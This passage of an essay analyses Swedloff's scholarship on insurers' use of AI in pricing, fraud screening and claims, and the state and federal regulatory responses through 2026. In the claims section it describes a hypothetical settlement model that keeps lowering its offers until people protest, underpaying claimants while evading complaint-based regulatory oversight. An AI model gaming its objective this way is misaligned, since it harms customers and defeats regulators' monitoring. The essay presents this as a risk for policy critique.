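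The difference in price must be substantial. Swedloff cites the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Liability Insurance*, under which an extra $100 on a $2,000 policy would not be enough. A single answer among thousands should rarely change a price much by itself, but answers can matter much more in combination. In the invented example about bicycles and storage units, a customer who rented a storage unit but had no bicycle would owe $870, and would pay $630 if he ticked the bicycle box by mistake. That $240 difference could well be substantial, and the customer would have had no way of knowing that the question mattered.

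Swedloff asks courts to adjust their standards but does not propose a new one. His examples suggest one possible test, whether an ordinary applicant could have foreseen that the answer would affect the price. Bernard would keep his coverage under that test, while someone who lied about his age to a life insurer would not. A court could also let the insurer deduct the missing premium from the claim, which would correct the price without leaving the customer uninsured.

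### Claims that nobody complains about

Insurers also use AI to look for fraud and to decide which claims to handle first. This should help honest customers if the software clears them faster. But Swedloff points out that cheaper investigations may lead insurers to investigate more people. Suppose 2 percent of one type of $10,000 claim are fraudulent, and an investigation always detects the fraud. Each investigation saves the insurer $200 on average, so investigating isn't worthwhile at $500 per claim. If software cuts the cost to $50, the insurer has a reason to investigate all of these claims, and 49 honest people may wait longer for their money for every fraud caught.

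In his more troubling example, a model learns how much to offer on claims. Suppose an insurer tells it to settle claims for the lowest reasonable amount and treats complaints, lawsuits and lost customers as signs that an offer was too low. The model offers $9,500 for a $10,000 loss and nobody objects, so it offers the next person with a similar loss $9,000. It keeps lowering its offers until people protest, then raises them slightly. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to cheat customers. Many customers don't know what their claim is worth, and others decide that a few hundred dollars is not worth a fight.

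Regulators often use complaints to find insurers that treat claimants badly. That method would fail here because the model has learned to keep its offers just above the level that causes complaints. An insurer could have a good complaint record and still underpay thousands of people. Driver A, who never complains, could pay a higher premium and then receive a lower settlement. Swedloff presents this as something AI might be learning to do and does not identify an insurer that has done it.

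Policyholders have since gone to court over related practices. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, families of patients in private Medicare plans allege that the insurer used a prediction tool to cut off payment for nursing care. They also allege that most denials were reversed on appeal but very few patients appealed, which is close to the situation Swedloff feared. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the insurer's fraud-screening software subjects their claims to extra scrutiny and delay. A federal judge in Illinois allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed in September 2023. Neither ruling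 decided whether the allegations were true.

Swedloff admits that solutions are difficult to find and suggests that states start by publishing the claims data they already collect, including how often and how quickly insurers pay. Researchers could use these figures to detect widespread delays or denials, but not the model that learns to make low offers, because an insurer that promptly paid $9,000 on every $10,000 loss would look excellent on both measures. To detect low offers, regulators would need to compare settlements with independent estimates of the losses for at least a sample of claims, including some from people who never complained.

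## How scholars, insurers and regulators responded, 2020 to 2026

Swedloff's 2020 article appears to have been cited more than debated. Talesh and Cunningham (2021), in *The Technologization of Insurance*, mention it in a footnote as background on the theoretical and moral questions that big data raises for insurers. In the same passage they complain that scholars know too little about how companies actually use these tools. From sixty interviews in cyber insurance, which covers businesses against hacking and data breaches, they found that AI was changing how insurers priced policies, but that its impact was "largely symbolic" and it did not help insurers manage uncertainty. Swedloff assumes that AI lets insurers price risk more precisely, and in this market it apparently did not. Cyber insurers have little past loss data, though, so the finding may not apply to car or homeowners insurance.

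Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) cites Swedloff's 2014 article, also as background. Cole, Fier and Marzen's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026) reviews the whole field for the NAIC's Journal of Insurance Regulation without citing him. None of these authors disputes his claims. Regulators and trade associations have dealt with many of the same problems since 2020, but nothing suggests that they were answering him or following his advice.

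### Schwarcz's rival proposal

Daniel Schwarcz published a more specific plan the same year, in *Towards a Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law*. He suggested that states repeal their bans on excessive and unfairly discriminatory rates for car and homeowners insurance. In exchange, each insurer would publish data on individual transactions, including the premium, the claims paid, the coverage, and the customer's zip code, income and membership in protected groups.

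People could then sue over practices with a disparate impact. An insurer could defend a pricing factor by showing that it predicts how often or how much people claim, even after controlling for the protected trait. In the earlier example of bicycles and storage units, the insurer would lose because customers' answers would no longer predict claims once the court controlled for group membership. The discount for burglar alarms would be allowed because alarms would still predict claims.

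Schwarcz illustrates the distinction with credit history. Suppose people with poor credit cost insurers more because they tend to have low incomes, and people with low incomes are more likely to file claims for losses only slightly above their deductible. Credit history is then a proxy for income. If people with poor credit instead cost more at every level of income, the insurer has a defense.

Schwarcz's standard is clearer for insurers than Swedloff's, but more lenient. Local crime rates presumably predict burglary claims among homeowners of every race, so an insurer could probably keep charging more in high-crime areas. Swedloff leans toward making other homeowners share that cost. His approach lets a regulator reject an accurate price because the wrong people are paying it. Schwarcz would mostly protect accurate prices unless the insurer had a less harmful way to achieve the same thing.

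Schwarcz also thinks state officials waste many hours trying to audit algorithms they lack the resources to understand, while Swedloff wants them to get better at the job. Schwarcz notes that they have handed more of this work to NAIC staff, who are not subject to state transparency laws. After repeal, driver A, the loyal customer who pays more because he never complains, could sue only if the practice also hurt a protected group. Schwarcz does recognize this problem, since he argues that some pricing factors mainly extract profit from people who are not sensitive to price, and that insurers cannot defend those factors as measures of risk.

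Legislatures have not adopted Swedloff's idea of private lawsuits. None of the state AI laws that Cole and colleagues reviewed in early 2026 expressly lets consumers sue an insurer for misusing AI, although bills in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island would have allowed such suits in health insurance.

### The insurers' objection

In April 2025 NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, published a paper that defended risk-based pricing and blamed new regulation on "unfounded notions" about big data and AI, according to Hilton (2025), in *NAMIC: Insurance AI regulation efforts driven by 'unfounded notions'*. As the law firm Browne Jacobson summarizes the argument, insurers need to predict losses accurately, more data and better models help them do it, and rules that limit accuracy therefore damage the business. NAMIC counted 18 states considering AI bills that it called "overly broad," and described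 the standards on algorithmic bias as "nebulous."

Swedloff could accept most of this. He agrees that AI may reduce adverse selection and moral hazard, and his examples assume that higher prices reflect real differences in risk. He would reply that accuracy does not settle who should pay. States already forbid some accurate prices, such as when they bar insurers from using race, and he asks whether those bans still achieve their purpose when a model can work around them. Defenders of risk-based pricing can answer that legislatures chose which traits to ban, and that a general test of disparate impact would add exceptions nobody voted for. That objection is a good reason for legislators to write the test themselves, but a weak reason to leave the bans ineffective.

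In a footnote, Swedloff also gives a reason to doubt that more data always improves accuracy. A model that examines enough variables will find some that are statistically significant by chance. If an insurer tested 1,000 variables unrelated to losses, using the usual 5 percent standard, about 50 would appear to matter. Competent modelers guard against this by checking their results on fresh data, so the risk is a reason to inspect models rather than ban them.

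He has less to say to the complaint about vague standards, since he sets no threshold of his own.

### How many insurers use machine learning

Between 2021 and 2025, the NAIC surveyed mostly larger insurers in four lines of business, and Cole and colleagues compiled the results. The percentages below include companies that were only planning or exploring the use of AI, so they overstate how many were using it.

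| Type of insurance | Survey year | Insurers surveyed | AI for any purpose | AI for rating or pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 40% |
| Homeowners | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 46% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | 40% |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 63%, including plan design |

Swedloff was right that insurers were turning to AI, but fewer were using it for pricing, the use that worries him most. Car insurers were twice as likely to report using it for claims (80 percent) as for pricing. The car figures are five years old, and use has probably grown since.

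The surveys define AI so broadly that they can't show how many insurers price the way Swedloff describes. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models as machine learning, although actuaries choose the variables in those models. A health insurer could therefore be included in the 63 percent without using a model that finds correlations automatically. The life figures are also hard to reconcile, because 94 life insurers reported using, planning or exploring AI for any purpose, yet 121 reportedly did so for underwriting alone.

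Some of the answers relate to Swedloff's other concerns. Insurers were using or considering AI to help decide how much to pay on claims, mainly with models bought from outside companies. About 16 percent of homeowners insurers and 12 percent of health insurers said that contracts for outside data or models limited what they could disclose to regulators. Among life insurers, 2 to 4 percent said so, depending on the use.

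### New York's tests for group differences

In July 2024 New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which gives guidance on AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. It covers all insurers, while the department's 2019 letter covered only life insurers. Cole and colleagues explain that insurers must still establish that a data source or model is not based in any way on a protected class. Taken literally, this requirement would be very hard to meet for a model whose variables all correlate slightly with race.

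But New York also requires insurers to test whether their AI systems unfairly affect a protected class, according to Insurance Insider's *Will State Farm's AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*. Under the letter, the insurer first checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate and fair explanation for the difference. Even with such an explanation, it must look for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs.

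This is close to what Swedloff wanted, since a disparate impact starts the inquiry but doesn't decide it. But New York has not adopted his proposal to publish the data. Insurers keep their tests on file for the department, and they test only for groups whose membership they know or can reasonably infer. They must still show a rational connection between the variables they use and the risk. This standard doesn't require proof of a cause, and an insurer could probably meet it with the kind of after-the-fact story that Swedloff distrusts.

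### Colorado's law and its unfinished testing rule

Colorado went further by putting its standard in a statute. Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in July 2021, bars insurers from using outside data or models that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. A practice discriminates unfairly if it correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately bad outcome for the group that exceeds what the underlying risk can reasonably justify. This last condition allows much risk-based pricing. In the bicycle example, group B pays $192 more than group A but costs the insurer $300 more, so the insurer could argue that the difference was justified even though its model had reconstructed the banned trait.

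Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1, adopted in September 2023, required life insurers to set up a system for finding and correcting racial discrimination in their use of outside data and models. Insurers are responsible for models they buy as well as those they build. An amended version took effect in October 2025 and also covers car and health insurers.

The second stage would specify how life insurers must test. Colorado released a draft in September 2023, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) points out that Colorado would make insurers test themselves continually, whereas in lending, regulators typically estimated borrowers' race themselves when investigating a lender after the fact. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed its own version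 of the rule in June 2024.

Under the draft, an insurer would compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups. A statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or 5 percent in premiums, would lead to further tests.

The further tests look for proxies. An insurer runs its statistical model once without race and once with it, then checks whether the weight on any other variable changes. If it does, some of that variable's apparent predictive power may have come from race. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study whether credit scores stood in for race and neighborhood income in car insurance, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*.

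In the bicycle example, a model that uses only whether the two answers match would predict a $240 difference in cost. Adding group membership would reduce that difference to zero and reveal the proxy. But if the insurer tested the bicycle and storage answers as two separate variables, neither would have any weight in the model, with or without group membership, so the test would miss the proxy. The initial comparison of premiums would still show the $192 difference between the groups, so it makes sense to compare prices before looking for the variable responsible.

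Another way to look for proxies is to test how well the permitted variables predict race. In the example, the two answers together identify a customer's group correctly 90 percent of the time. That result would alert a regulator to the danger, but, as *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cautions, it shows only that a model could discriminate by proxy, not how much a particular model does.

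These tests all depend on knowing people's race, which most insurers do not record. Colorado's draft would have insurers estimate race from first names, surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Errors in the estimates can hide a real difference in premiums. Suppose group B's premiums are 8 percent higher than group A's, the groups are the same size, and the method puts 20 percent of each group in the wrong one. If the errors are unrelated to price, the insurer will measure a difference of only about 4.7 percent, which is below the threshold for further tests.

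Regulators disagree about whether to accept such estimates. Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination*, surveyed insurance regulators in all fifty states and received ten responses. Three respondents objected to BIFSG, one of them citing a high error rate. Another thought insurers should ask customers to volunteer their race for testing. That would avoid errors from inferring race, although the people who answered might differ from those who refused.

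### The NAIC's approach

Far more states have followed the NAIC, which issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. By August 2025, 24 states had adopted it, according to Cole and colleagues. Insurers in those states should have a written program for managing AI, with senior managers in charge, and should keep records on their models for regulators to inspect. The NAIC has also drafted an AI evaluation tool, a set of questions examiners can use to find out where a company relies on AI and how it controls the risks.

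The bulletin does little to advance Swedloff's main proposal. It is meant to reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome," which it defines as a decision that harms a consumer by violating existing insurance standards. If those standards allow an accurate price that burdens a protected group, the bulletin allows it too. A state can adopt the bulletin without requiring a comparison of prices by race. Cole and colleagues suggest adding baseline fairness tests, with a recommended frequency, and having insurers report on their use of AI in their annual statements. They describe these additions as guidance rather than requirements.

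The regulators who answered Cavanaugh and colleagues seemed ready to go beyond existing standards. Most did not think checking rates for actuarial soundness was enough to resolve their concerns about unfair discrimination. Most agreed that insurers should use several kinds of test, including tests of a model's effects, and give a rational explanation for the data they use. They worried about homeownership, occupation and credit scores as rating factors in car insurance, but mostly not about marital status, which Schwarcz lists among the factors that reinforce inequality. However, the ten volunteers may not represent the other forty states, and few of the ten had laws or rules under way beyond the NAIC bulletin.

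Texas has taken a different position in its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The act prohibits people from using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and evidence of a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. The discrimination section does not apply to insurers already covered by the state's insurance laws on unfair discrimination, so its effect on their prices is probably small. But the legislature chose the test of intent that Swedloff thinks models can defeat.

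### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal law has offered only weak protection against race discrimination in insurance. Wriggins (2022) noted that no federal law directly bans it in car insurance, and that authorities had applied fair housing law inconsistently to homeowners insurance.

Since 2025 the federal government has been moving away from Swedloff's position. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its rule on discriminatory effects, which it had interpreted to cover homeowners insurance. Removing the rule would not by itself stop homeowners from suing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Drivers and life insurance customers have no equivalent federal claim.

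The administration has also challenged state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 called for a single national standard and told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous. The order exempted some subjects, such as child safety, but not insurance. The NAIC expressed "deep concern" and warned of damaging uncertainty.

Cole and colleagues think the McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably protect state insurance rules, because under that act a general federal law does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance. They concede that no court has decided this. Their argument is stronger for rules written specifically for insurers, such as New York's letter and Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1, than for general AI laws that also cover insurance. Colorado passed such a law for high-risk AI in 2024 and later delayed it to June 30, 2026 to leave time for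 changes. As enacted, it treated insurers subject to the state's insurance rules on data and models as compliant. An insurer's duties in Colorado therefore depend mainly on the insurance rules, whatever happens to the broader law.
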